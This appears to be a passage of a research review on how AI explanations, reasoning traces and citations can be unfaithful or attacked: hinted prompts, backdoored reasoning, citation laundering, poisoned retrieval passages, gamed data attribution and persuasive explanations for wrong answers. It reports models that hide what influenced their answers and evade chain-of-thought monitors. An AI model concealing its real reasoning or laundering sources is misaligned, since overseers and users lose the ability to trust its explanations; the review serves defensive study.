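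Arcuschin and colleagues used 4,834 pairs and sampled ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to the whole group of similar questions leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points.
- The question it got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

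The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude Haiku 3.5, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

That same Claude model acknowledged only a quarter of the hints in Anthropic's study, but the two results don't conflict. The rate in the hint test is a share of the answers that a hint changed, whereas the rate in Arcuschin and colleagues' study is a share of all pairs, most of which a good model gets right. Their evidence about what causes an answer is also less direct, because reversing a question might lead a model to recall different facts, in which case the reasoning could be faithful each time. However, they found that a model's internal activations partly encode the leaning before the reasoning begins, and that models sometimes change the facts they cite to suit the answer.

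### When an adversary writes part of the prompt

In the hint test, a researcher adds a hint to the prompt to influence the model's answer. Anyone else who writes part of the prompt can do the same, and both the answer and the rationale may then mislead. For example, a loan applicant could add a line to a supporting document saying that a senior officer has already approved the loan. If the model approves it and the rationale cites only the applicant's income, the clerk reviewing the decision has no reason to look at that line. This is an explanation-preserving attack, and it requires no access to the model.

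Outside text often reaches a model through tools, such as a program that searches the web or reads email. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested whether the route matters. They gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call, with identical wording. They then measured how often the answer matched the preference although the reasoning never recorded a decision to tailor it:

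$$\text{unadmitted matches} = \text{matches} \times (1 - \text{share of matches admitted}).$$

If half of the answers match the preference and the reasoning admits 40% of those matches, unadmitted matches make up 30% of all answers. This share was higher for tool results than for user messages in every model, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Models also admitted less when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when they read a summary.

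Gema and colleagues then asked GPT-5.6-Luna to detect answers that followed a preference. It scored 0.71 to 0.73, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Showing the model the reasoning as well as the answer helped slightly when the preference was in the user's message, but gave no clear benefit when the preference came from a tool.

These results are suggestive, but some of the matches may be coincidences, since each question had two sides and answers matched the preference only 43% to 58% of the time. If models pay less attention to tool results, more of the matches there would be accidental, and in those cases there would be no influence for the reasoning to mention. The information was also ordinary background about a user, and an attacker would presumably choose wording with a stronger effect on the model.

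### Poisoned rationales

An adversary who controls training can build a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer into the model. *MirageBackdoor* (2026) considers an attacker who publishes a backdoored model for others to download. When the trigger appears, the model still writes reasoning that looks natural and sound, but it gives a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. A reader who assumes that the answer follows from the reasoning would miss the attack. Comparing the reasoning's conclusion with the answer might expose it.

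*Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) describes the reverse attack, which poisoned only the reasoning in the training examples in order to change the answers as well. This proved surprisingly hard, because most answers did not follow the poisoned reasoning. *MirageBackdoor* exploits this same loose connection between reasoning and answer.

Training data can weaken the connection between a model's written reasoning and its answer even when nobody intends it. Developers often have correct answers but no reasoning to train on, so they show a model the answer and have it write the reasoning. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) finds that knowing the answer anchors the text, which then justifies the answer instead of deriving it. A model trained on such text has to solve new problems without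 knowing the answer, so the examples don't match the task.

### Changing the reasoning text

Changing a model's reasoning partway through tests more directly whether the reasoning affects the answer. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) did this with nine open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine could solve. They altered each model's own reasoning at one of five points, for instance by adding a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. They then let the model continue eight times and counted it as robust if most continuations reached the right answer.

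The models nearly always recovered from changes to their reasoning, although early changes did more harm and small models coped less well. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" often marked where a model began to correct itself. Paraphrasing the reasoning lowered accuracy, apparently because it removed these expressions of doubt. Recovering from irrelevant or misleading text sometimes made the reasoning more than 200% longer. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports that models often reach the correct answer after someone inserts an error into their reasoning. The presence of a mistake in a chain of thought is therefore poor evidence that the answer depends on that mistake.

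Models are much easier to sway when a question has no single correct answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open-weight models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein appeared more than 99% of the time. They then inserted text into the model's reasoning that gave a reason to leave out the expected item. The reason was either plausible or openly hostile to humanity. Across 50 such questions, the expected item then appeared only 7% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and the reason.

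Hao and colleagues then asked the models why the item was missing. When the reason was hostile, the models disclosed it in 1% to 18% of replies and usually gave a respectable but unrelated reason instead. When the reason was plausible, they disclosed it in 14% to 71% of replies. These figures probably understate how often the models disclosed the reason for an actual omission, because the researchers also asked the question after lists that still contained the item. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the plausible reason in 35% of replies but had omitted the item from only 56% of lists, so its rate for actual omissions could be as high as 63%. For the hostile reason, the same correction raises its rate from 5% to at most 7%.

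If a model mistakes an outsider's text for its own reasoning, it may act on that text and later present the decision as its own.

### When the model has to write the steps

A common defence of rationales is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out the steps. If an adversary's plan requires such a task, the steps have to appear in the text, where a monitor can find them. Emmons and colleagues made this argument in 2025 with experiments on Gemini models. Dhoot and colleagues tested it more widely by replacing the simple hint with one the model had to decode, for example by turning letters into numbers, adding them and taking the remainder after dividing by four.

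For most models, unadmitted use of the hint fell almost to chance. GPT-5.5's $\Delta$ dropped from 0.38 to 0.05. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed the harder hints fairly often, but nearly always showed the decoding. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-122B at 0.17, though its hints were of a different kind. The experiment doesn't show whether a model was unable to decode a hint silently or became less willing to use it after reasoning about it.

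Whether a task requires written steps also depends on the model. Most of the eleven models needed them to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 gained at most 12 percentage points of accuracy from writing them. If monitoring relies on a task requiring written steps, this must be rechecked for each new model. However, models often wrote out their decoding even when they didn't need to, a habit that Dhoot and colleagues think training could remove.

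Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, point out that the answer may need written steps while the influence on it does not. They removed one fact at a time from a prompt and measured how the answers changed. Let $p_1$ be the probability of a given answer with the fact present and $p_0$ the probability without it. If $p_1$ is larger, then at least a share

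$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

of those answers owe something to the fact. A monitorable chain of thought should credit the fact at least that often, so they divide the share of answers whose reasoning credits it by $R$ and cap the score at 1. Suppose the lender's model refuses an applicant in 80% of runs, and in 60% once the postcode is gone. Then $R = 0.25$, and if the reasoning cites the postcode in 5% of refusals, the score is 0.2.

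One study looked at answers that the model gave less than 1% of the time without reasoning, to make sure that the written steps were necessary. On a task with ten thyroid conditions, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct diagnoses, and an entry about thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never used either fact openly.

Bürger and colleagues also took reasoning written without one of these facts and added the fact only when the model was ready to answer. This produced 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for thyroxine. Most of the influence therefore came through the reasoning, by biasing steps that were about something else.

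The two sets of results are compatible because decoding a hint takes several steps, whereas a patient's sex or an applicant's postcode can affect a judgement without the model writing a sentence about it. An adversary who can choose the cue would pick one that the model doesn't have to work out. Bürger and colleagues tested models of at most 31 billion parameters on harmless tasks, so it is uncertain how often this happens in the largest models. Their score also has a loophole, because a model that credited every fact in the prompt would get full marks.

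### Making rationales more faithful

Asking models to be more open has mixed effects. Gema and colleagues instructed their models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and state how it shaped the answer. The gap in openness between tool results and user messages narrowed in seven of the 15 models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed largely because the models became less open about user messages. Telling models that a monitor would read their reasoning did not reliably close the gap either.

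Training can also make a model less open. Dhoot and colleagues applied the hint test to successive training stages of OLMo 3, which its developers publish. After training on example answers, the model did not disclose the hint in 43% of the cases where it followed one, and it often wrote that it was giving in. After training on preferences between answers, the figure was 57%, and the model more often constructed an argument that led to the hinted option. The final stage of reinforcement learning made it follow fewer hints but did not restore its openness. The study covered only one family of models and used only simple hints.

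Developers could instead reward faithful reasoning directly. Young cites work in which fine-tuning for consistent reasoning narrowed the gap between what models write and what drives their answers. But developers can only reward what a judge can observe, and Dhoot and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which training against a monitor could lead a model to disguise its reasoning while the bad behaviour continued.

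Other methods restrict what can influence the answer. In Faithful CoT, which Young describes, the model translates a question into a program, and running the program produces the answer. However, the model may still be biased when it writes the program, and many questions can't be turned into code.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) changes the prompt instead, removing any hint that the explanation doesn't credit so that it can no longer affect the answer. The paper proves that the explanation then credits every hint that still changes an answer, an admission rate of 100%. The proof assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt and that a second model correctly recognises whether the explanation credits the hint. The first assumption fails for chatbots that sample their answers, and an adversary could attack the second by writing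 a hint that the second model misjudges.

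## Citations and other claims about where an answer came from

A citation refers to a document outside the model. The reader can check whether that document supports the answer, but not whether the model took the answer from it. An adversary can exploit this by citing a respectable source for a false answer. If authors are paid according to how much their work shaped a model's answers, false claims about where an answer came from can also redirect the payments.

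### Two ways to name a source

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program called the retriever chooses passages to add to the prompt. It turns the question into a vector, compares it with the stored vector for each passage in a collection, and adds the few closest passages, each with a label such as [S2].

The usual way to get citations is to ask the model for them. The model writes a label as it would any other token, or adds labels in a second pass over the finished answer. Neither procedure ties the label to the passage that shaped the answer. Some developers train models to cite better. *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) replaced the vector of each citation token with the average of the vectors in the cited document, so that the label carries some of the document's meaning. But it still graded citations by whether the document supports the sentence, even though a document can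 support a sentence without being its source.

The other way is to remove passages and see how the answer changes. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) removes random sets of passages and measures the original answer's probability each time. It then fits a linear model, much as LIME does with words, and uses the fitted weights as the passages' scores. A simpler method, leave-one-out, removes one passage at a time. AttriBoT is a fast approximation of leave-one-out.

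Suppose a customer asks the lender's chatbot for the longest loan term, and it answers "25 years". Passages A and B both give that figure, and passage C is about fees. The table shows how probable the answer is with each set of passages.

| Passages in the prompt | Probability of "25 years" |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.9 |
| A and B | 0.9 |
| A and C | 0.9 |
| B and C | 0.9 |
| A | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 |
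| C | 0.2 |
| None | 0.2 |

Leave-one-out gives every passage a score of zero, because A and B each support the answer when the other is removed. An attacker who plants two copies of a false statement can therefore hide both from leave-one-out. A linear model fitted to all eight rows detects both A and B. The probability averages 0.9 in the rows with A and 0.55 in the rows without it, so A scores 0.35. B also scores 0.35, and C scores 0.

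If the model had learned the answer during training, the probability would be 0.9 in every row and all three passages would score zero, but the chatbot might still cite one of them.

### Citing a passage for something the model already knew

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (November 2026) measured how often models cite passages they did not use in *Cited but Unused*. They looked for a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original number instead of the false one, it was relying on its memory rather than the passages. In one case, the edited passages dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, but the model wrote 1977, the true date, and cited three of those passages.

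In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of answers from memory rose with model size, from 1.2% at 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% at 14 billion. It was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims taken from the passages.

These rates depend on how believable the false number is. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the researchers moved dates by two to five years, and 16.3% of the time when they moved them by more than a century. A model is arguably right not to date the first iPhone to 1967, so the test partly measures resistance to implausible text. An early version of the test also left the true date in some passage titles, and correcting this cut Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%.

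The standard way to check a citation is with an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another. Abbas and colleagues tried four, and none could tell claims made from memory apart from claims based on the passages well enough to be useful. They argue that such checks are bound to fail because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. The argument is a good one for ordinary passages, but the edited passages in their test contradicted the remembered number, so an accurate checker should have detected the contradiction. The poor results are therefore also due to the checkers' failure to detect a changed date.

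Abbas and colleagues then built a detector that runs the model with and without the passages and compares its uncertainty at the token where the number appears. If the model had memorized the number, the passages change that uncertainty little. Depending on the model, the detector had a 70% to 88% chance of ranking a claim from memory as more suspicious than one from the passages, where guessing gives 50%. ContextCite, which they tried only on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 51%, against the detector's 78% on that model.

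The detector's main weakness is that it measures what the model can produce from memory, but the model often uses the passages instead. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the numbers without any passages, but it followed the edited passages in 191 of those cases. The detector's score falls to 65% on these 220 claims. It also does worse when it isn't given the number in the answer to examine.

Whether such a detector is worth using depends on the cost of its errors. If missing a claim from memory is $c$ times as bad as a false alarm, flagging claims pays only when

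$$\text{share of flags that are correct} > \frac{1}{1+c}.$$

When errors are weighted equally, the threshold is 50%, and the detector did not exceed 45% on any model. With $c = 3$, the threshold is 25%, and flagging reduced the weighted total of errors by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B but by less than 8% for each of the other models.

### How one model decides whether to cite

Van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *How Do LLMs Cite?* to find out what triggers a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied activations from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation bracket instead of ending the sentence.

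One important signal was a name that appeared in both the document and the question, such as "Uganda" in a question about its capital. Although the question was identical in both runs, copying the activation at that name from one run to the other was enough to switch the citation on or off. Many components in the middle and later layers also contributed, and disrupting one attention head removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour. The activation at the answer was not among the strongest influences. The researchers conclude that a shortcut based on matching names can produce the citation while a separate process produces the answer.

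When van Dort and Heuss amplified by 20% the components that favour citing, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed, with almost no effect on its answers. Someone who controls the weights might use a similar adjustment to make unsupported answers look well sourced.

The evidence comes from one model and mostly from short prompts with a single document. The researchers did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap. On harder questions that required several documents, the same adjustment raised the share of answers citing exactly the right ones from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

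### Citation laundering

If citations depend on such shortcuts, a model can take an answer from one document and cite another. *CiteShade* (Guo, September 2026) calls this citation laundering. The attacker controls one retrieved document, such as a web page or an uploaded file, but cannot change the model, the retriever or the other documents. Suppose the lender's chatbot retrieves its official terms, a regulator's guide and a broker's web page. If the attack succeeds, the chatbot repeats the broker's false claim about fees but cites the regulator's guide, which does not support it.

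Guo tested six small open-weight models on 100 questions from each of two datasets, MultiModalQA and HotpotQA. The prompt always contained three documents, and at least one of them supported the correct answer. The malicious document contained no instructions to the model. An answer counts as laundered if it contains the attacker's false claim and cites the trusted document. The table gives percentages before and after the attack.

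| Model | Cites the trusted document, no attack (MultiModalQA) | False answer (MultiModalQA) | Laundered (MultiModalQA) | Laundered (HotpotQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1 | 0 → 48 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25 | 1 → 68 | 0 → 13 | 3 → 23 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65 | 2 → 91 | 2 → 30 | 12 → 38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60 | 2 → 80 | 1 → 9 | 13 → 19 |
| Phi-4-mini | 41 | 4 → 88 | 3 → 27 | 11 → 42 |
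| Gemma-4-E4B | 36 | 5 → 85 | 1 → 64 | 7 → 49 |

Making a model repeat a false claim was much easier than controlling which document it cited. The highest laundering rate was 84%, for Gemma-4-E4B, but in that test the malicious document also told the model what to answer and cite. Some of the HotpotQA results look less impressive compared with their baselines, because 13% of Qwen3-8B's answers met the definition of laundering without any attack.

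Guo concludes that a model's vulnerability depends on how readily it cites. The table supports this only for Qwen2-VL-2B, which has almost no citations to launder. Among the other five models, Qwen3-8B cited the trusted document in 60% of its ordinary MultiModalQA answers and had the lowest laundering rate, while Gemma-4-E4B cited it in 36% and had the highest.

An attack also fails if the retriever never selects the malicious document. Guo tested retrieval separately with a collection of about 500 documents. Malicious text written by a language model reached the top five results 97% of the time, compared with 26% to 39% for single sentences based on templates. Real collections are often thousands of times larger, so a planted document would face more competition.

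### Checking which document shaped the answer

Guo also tried two common filters, and neither solved the problem. One looks for text to which a language model assigns low probability, but the model-written documents had a perplexity of 12.2, close to the 10.3 of ordinary text. The other checks whether the cited document supports the claim. It caught most of the laundered answers, but it also rejected 59% of the citations in ordinary answers, too many for practical use.

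Guo therefore proposes a counterfactual defence, which removes each document in turn to see which one mattered. Let $S$ be the retrieved documents and $Q$ the question. The influence of document $S_i$ is

$$\Delta_i = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, S)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid Q, S \setminus \{S_i\})\big),$$

where KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The software ignores citation labels in this calculation and compares the cited document's influence with the largest influence of any document:

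$$\text{gap} = \max_i \Delta_i - \Delta_{\text{cited}}.$$

If three documents have influences of 4.6, 0.1 and 0, and the model cites the second, the gap is 4.5. When the gap exceeds a threshold, the software removes the most influential document and generates a new answer.

Guo also used this measure to estimate how many laundered answers came from the malicious document. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, that document had the most influence on only 5 of the 13 laundered MultiModalQA answers. The cited document had the most influence on seven others, so by this definition their citations were accurate. Counting only the first five would reduce the laundering rate from 13% to 5%. But $\Delta_i$ reflects any change in the answer's wording, so a trusted document can score highly without supplying the false claim, and 5% may be too low. In a separate test of simpler attacks, Guo measured influence only on the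 probability of the false answer, and the malicious document had the most influence every time.

The defence runs the model once with all the documents and once more with each document removed in turn, so three documents take 4 runs and twenty take 21. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it reduced laundering from 13% to 7%, with false alarms on 15% of answers that had citations. It did better against documents that contained explicit instructions, reducing laundering from 13% to 3% with 6% false alarms. The correct answer returned in about 40% of the flagged cases.

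The defence was much less useful on Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, which often cite a document other than the most influential one even without an attack. A threshold high enough to allow those ordinary mismatches caught no laundering, and a threshold of zero gave false alarms on 28% to 45% of answers. An attacker who knew about the defence made the cited document more influential, which raised laundering on Qwen2.5-VL-3B to 21% without the defence and 12% with it.

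Because the defence removes one document at a time, two malicious documents making the same claim could also mask each other's influence, as A and B did in the loan example. Guo's attacker controlled only one document, so the experiments did not test this.

### Tracing planted passages after a complaint

Real attackers may well plant more than one passage. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) planted five passages for each question in their main experiments and tried to find them after a user reported a wrong answer. Their system, RAGOrigin, works in three steps.

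1. It ranks the collection by similarity to the question and gives the passages to the model five at a time. It stops once only half of the batches reproduce the wrong answer.
2. It scores each passage in those batches on its similarity to the question, how well it helps a second language model predict the question, and how well it helps that model predict the wrong answer. It puts the three scores on a common scale and averages them.
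3. It divides the passages into two clusters and labels the higher-scoring one as planted.

The main tests used GPT-4o-mini to answer questions. On Natural Questions, a dataset with about 2.7 million passages, RAGOrigin correctly labelled 98% to 100% of the passages it examined, depending on which of nine attacks was used. The attacks succeeded on 69% to 99% of the target questions in this dataset before Zhang and colleagues removed the passages that RAGOrigin had flagged, and on none afterwards.

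ContextCite and AttriBoT did much worse in the same nine tests. ContextCite's accuracy was 64% to 76%, and AttriBoT's was 53% to 69%. A perplexity filter that caught none of the planted passages still scored 50% to 64%, because at least half of the passages were harmless. Zhang and colleagues blame the two methods' reliance on a single measure of a passage's contribution. Redundancy among the planted passages probably matters too, especially for AttriBoT, which leaves four of them in the prompt when it removes the fifth.

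The comparison is somewhat unfair to ContextCite, which is meant to explain an answer rather than find planted text. Two of RAGOrigin's three scores measure how closely a passage fits the question. This is a good way to recognise text written for that question, but a genuine passage on the same subject can also score highly.

RAGOrigin also relies on users to report errors honestly. An attacker could report a correct answer as false, so that the system flags the genuine passages behind it and the operator deletes them. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a person check the flagged passages before they are deleted.

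### The influence of training examples

When a model answers from memory, the source is somewhere in its training data. Influence functions score the effect of a training example $z$ on the model's prediction for a test example $z_{\text{test}}$ as

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta)^{\top} H_\theta^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $L$ is the loss (the error that training reduces), and $H_\theta$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A positive score means that giving $z$ more weight in training would have reduced the loss on $z_{\text{test}}$. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) gives the formula with the opposite sign. The formula requires a loss with a single lowest point, which large neural networks don't have, so for language models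 it is only an approximation.

Suppose a model has one weight, the gradient is 3 for the test example and 2 for the training example, and the second derivative is 4. The influence is $3 \times 2 / 4 = 1.5$. If the training example's gradient were 4, its influence would be 3. A large gradient often means that the model fits an example badly, so a training example can have a high influence because the model has not learned it well.

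### Who would gain if influence earned money

Several researchers have proposed paying data contributors according to how much their data influences a model's outputs. In a common version, an auditor finds the $k$ most influential training examples for each tested output and pays the same amount for each example. With $k = 10$ and 100 outputs, there are 1,000 payments, so a contributor whose examples earn 20 of them gets 2% of the money.

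A contributor could cheat by making its data look more influential. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) consider a developer who retrains a model periodically, so a contributor can use what it learns from one round to prepare data for the next. The contributor can make only small changes to real examples. In the first attack, it trains its own models on similar data and adjusts its examples until they are influential in those models. In the second, it needs only the answers of the developer's current model, and it alters examples so that this model gets them wrong, because unusual examples tend to have more influence.

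Both attacks worked in experiments on image classification and text generation. The paper's abstract reports that the second attack inflated payments *by* 185% to 643%, while its introduction reports that payments rose *to* between 185% and 643% of the original amount. Even if the introduction is correct, a contributor due 1% of the money would receive between 1.85% and 6.43% without supplying more useful data.

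The person who trains the model can also favour a contributor, perhaps in return for a share of the payment. Yadav and colleagues studied this case, keeping the training data fixed and calculating influence honestly. They searched for slightly different model weights that would make a chosen example the most influential. They succeeded for 64% of the examples they tried from CIFAR-10, 74% from Caltech-101 and 88% from a dataset of pet photographs, with accuracy falling by at most 3 percentage points. Giving the example more weight in training never worked within the same accuracy limit.

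These were linear classifiers with at most about 206,000 weights, trained on features from an existing image network. The attack needs gradients of the influence scores, which were demanding to compute even at that size. Yadav and colleagues also prove that some examples have an influence that no choice of weights can change, so a corrupt trainer could not favour every contributor.

The developer pays the authors, so it would gain from making them look less influential. Keating, Torp and colleagues show in *FU-AUTHOR*, a November 2026 workshop paper, how a developer could do this without any access to the auditor's method. They trained a small language model, NanoGPT, on 20 books and treated 15 of them as works whose authors were owed money. They then trained it further on those 15, which should reduce the books' gradients and therefore their influence. In a stronger version of the attack,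 they also made the model partly unlearn the five books that required no payment, which should increase those books' influence.

The results depended on how the auditor measured influence. With TRAK, one of two methods designed for large models, the authors' share of each dollar fell from 72 cents to 65 after the extra training alone, and to 26 with strong unlearning as well, a cut that the researchers put at 62.5%. With LoGra, the other method, the version with strong unlearning cut their share by 16.7%. In a separate demonstration, the altered model wrote text about Luke Skywalker and the Death Star, and the payment due to George Lucas fell from 45 cents to 10.

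Keating and colleagues argue that the developer gets more value from the authors' books while paying less for them. As evidence, they report that when another language model was asked which book a generated passage most resembled, it was right 82% of the time after the strong attack, up from 67%. However, the altered model's accuracy at predicting the next token in unseen text from the same books fell from 68% to 48%. It seems to have become better at imitating the books' style but worse at predicting their content, and for most developers that loss outweighs the gain.

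They also describe both steps as ordinary operations that a developer could defend in public. That is plausible for extra training on the authors' books, which cut TRAK payments by about 9%, but a developer would find it harder to explain why its model had to unlearn books that cost nothing to use.

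## People as the target of misleading explanations

An adversary who can't change a model or its answer may still control the explanation that people read. If a lender's chatbot wrongly tells an applicant that they don't qualify for a loan, a persuasive explanation could stop them from appealing. To measure this kind of attack, researchers have to study how much people trust an answer, what they believe after reading it, or what they choose.

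### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) consider an attacker who controls only the wording of explanations. The attacker might change the prompt template of a hospital's decision-support tool, or rewrite the explanation before it appears on screen, but cannot change the question, the model's answer or the other options.

To produce the explanations, they gave Llama 3.3 70B a multiple-choice question and one of its answers, and told it to persuade users that the answer was correct. Each prompt also fixed four features of the text:

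- **Reasoning:** seven options, including step-by-step reasoning, an analogy, a "what if" scenario and a plain statement.
- **Evidence:** citations and statistics, equations and proofs, or only a general appeal to patterns the model has learned.
- **Tone:** flattering, empathetic or neutral.
- **Format:** plain prose, or text with visual emphasis such as bullet points, bold type and emoji.

In a sample question, the AI's answer is that "upward movement of the epiglottis" keeps food out of the larynx during swallowing. The explanation compares the epiglottis to a smart lid that covers the airway, and cites a physiology textbook with its ISBN. The comparison is good, but it contradicts the answer, because the epiglottis folds down to cover the airway.

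The 205 participants each saw 40 questions in random order. The AI's answer was correct for 10 questions and wrong for 30. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave a reason for the rating, which could be the explanation, their own confidence in the answer, their attitude to AI or something else.

Let $T(u,q,e)$ be the trust that user $u$ reports on question $q$ after reading explanation $e$. Fan and colleagues define the trust miscalibration gap as

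$$\Delta T(q,s) = \mathbb{E}_u\big[T(u,q,e_A(q,s))\big] - \mathbb{E}_u\big[T(u,q,e_B(q))\big],$$

where $e_A(q,s)$ is an adversarial explanation with the combination of features $s$, $e_B(q)$ is a benign explanation, and $\mathbb{E}_u$ is the average over users. If trust averages 5.1 with the adversarial explanation and 4.6 with the benign one, the gap is 0.5. A large positive gap means that people are susceptible to that framing.

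The table gives the mean trust ratings. GPT-4o had graded the questions by difficulty.

| Ratings | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Participant relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Participant relied on prior knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Participant relied on their attitude to AI | 4.03 | 3.98 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Medium questions | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Hard questions | 4.73 | 4.53 |

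Participants named the explanation as their reason about 65% of the time, whether the answer was right or wrong. They recognised many wrong answers to easy questions, but on hard ones they trusted wrong answers slightly more than correct ones. They also trusted wrong answers more in biology and medicine (5.10, compared with 4.76 for correct answers) and in business. In mathematics, law and history, they rated wrong answers at least a point lower than correct ones.

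Citations and statistics raised trust in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone generally did better than flattery or empathy. Fan and colleagues conclude that misleading explanations work best when they resemble expert communication. The two most effective combinations, with gaps of 0.91 and 0.86, both used a neutral tone with citations or statistics.

The ranking of individual combinations is less reliable than the preference for citations and a neutral tone, which is based on many more ratings. If the roughly 7,500 ratings were spread evenly over the 126 combinations, each would have about 45 ratings of wrong answers and 15 of correct ones. Given how much the ratings varied, a gap based on so few ratings has a standard error of about 0.5, and the largest of 126 gaps could easily reach 0.91 by chance.

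### What the comparison leaves open

The formula is meant to measure the effect of framing while the answer stays fixed. In the experiment, however, the benign explanations supported correct answers and the adversarial ones supported wrong answers, so the framing and the correctness of the answer changed together. A cleaner test would show everyone the same wrong answer, with a plain explanation for some people and a persuasive one for others. If the plain explanation also received a trust rating of 4.5, the framing would have had no effect. Fan and colleagues could make this comparison with their own data, because each of the four features had a plain option, but they report gaps relative to the ratings of correct answers.

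They describe trust as nearly identical when people relied on the explanation (averages of 4.53 and 4.59). The difference was not significant, which does not prove that the averages are equal, but its 95% confidence interval, from −0.05 to 0.18, rules out a large difference in those trials.

The choice of trials for the comparison is a more serious problem. Participants gave their reason after seeing the answer, so anyone who recognised an error would probably have chosen prior knowledge as the reason. That would remove the trial from the explanation group and leave mostly trials in which people couldn't tell whether the answer was right. Similar ratings for right and wrong answers in that group are then unsurprising. Over all trials, correct answers scored 0.37 higher, so the formula gives an overall gap of −0.37, although the paper's introduction describes a positive gap.

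Trust ratings also don't measure what people would decide. On the sample survey page, participants rate how much they trust the explanation. They never had to choose an answer themselves, so someone could rate an explanation 5 out of 7 and still pick a different option.

Participants also had little chance to check what they read. The survey warned people who left the page, and the researchers excluded nine who did so more than five times. This kept participants attentive but discouraged them from looking up a cited textbook. The results therefore apply best to readers who accept citations without checking them.

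Fan and colleagues also looked at whether people become warier with practice. Average trust fell by 0.005 per question, or about 0.2 over the whole survey. The researchers counted an attack as detected whenever a participant rated a wrong answer 3 or lower. After ten detected attacks in a row, trust in the next answer averaged about 2, compared with 4.1 after one. But someone who has just given ten low ratings is likely to give another, so the pattern may reflect differences between people more than learning.

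### Hiding a model's bias from law students

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, kept the model fixed and changed only its explanation. Their model was a set of if-then rules for predicting whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime, and it used race and gender. They asked 47 law students which features such a model should and shouldn't use. They then generated simpler rule sets that imitated the model's predictions while including or leaving out the features the students cared about most.

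In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions past jail terms and missed court dates | Would deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Second explanation | No | No | 70% |
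| Third explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

All three explanations agreed with the model on at least 97% of test cases, so the students could not have discovered the deception by comparing predictions. An explanation can leave out race and still predict the model's decisions if other features carry the same information. In the lending example, suppose everyone in the disfavoured postcode rents their home and nobody elsewhere does. The explanation "refuses renters" would then match every decision of a model that uses only the postcode.

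Each group had about ten students, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between 9% and 88% is too large to be due to chance. The students also answered a yes-or-no question about using the model, which is closer to a real decision than a trust rating. The model was a small classifier that used a table of facts about each defendant. A language model could describe such a system just as selectively in prose, but the study did not test that.

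### Changing what people believe

In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) tested misleading heat maps for a small neural network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. In the deceptive condition, they reversed the network's label and highlighted words that supported the reversed label. They recruited 200 people and removed 60 who answered too quickly or always gave the same answer. The other 140 rated their agreement that the label was correct from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), giving 3,500 answers in total.

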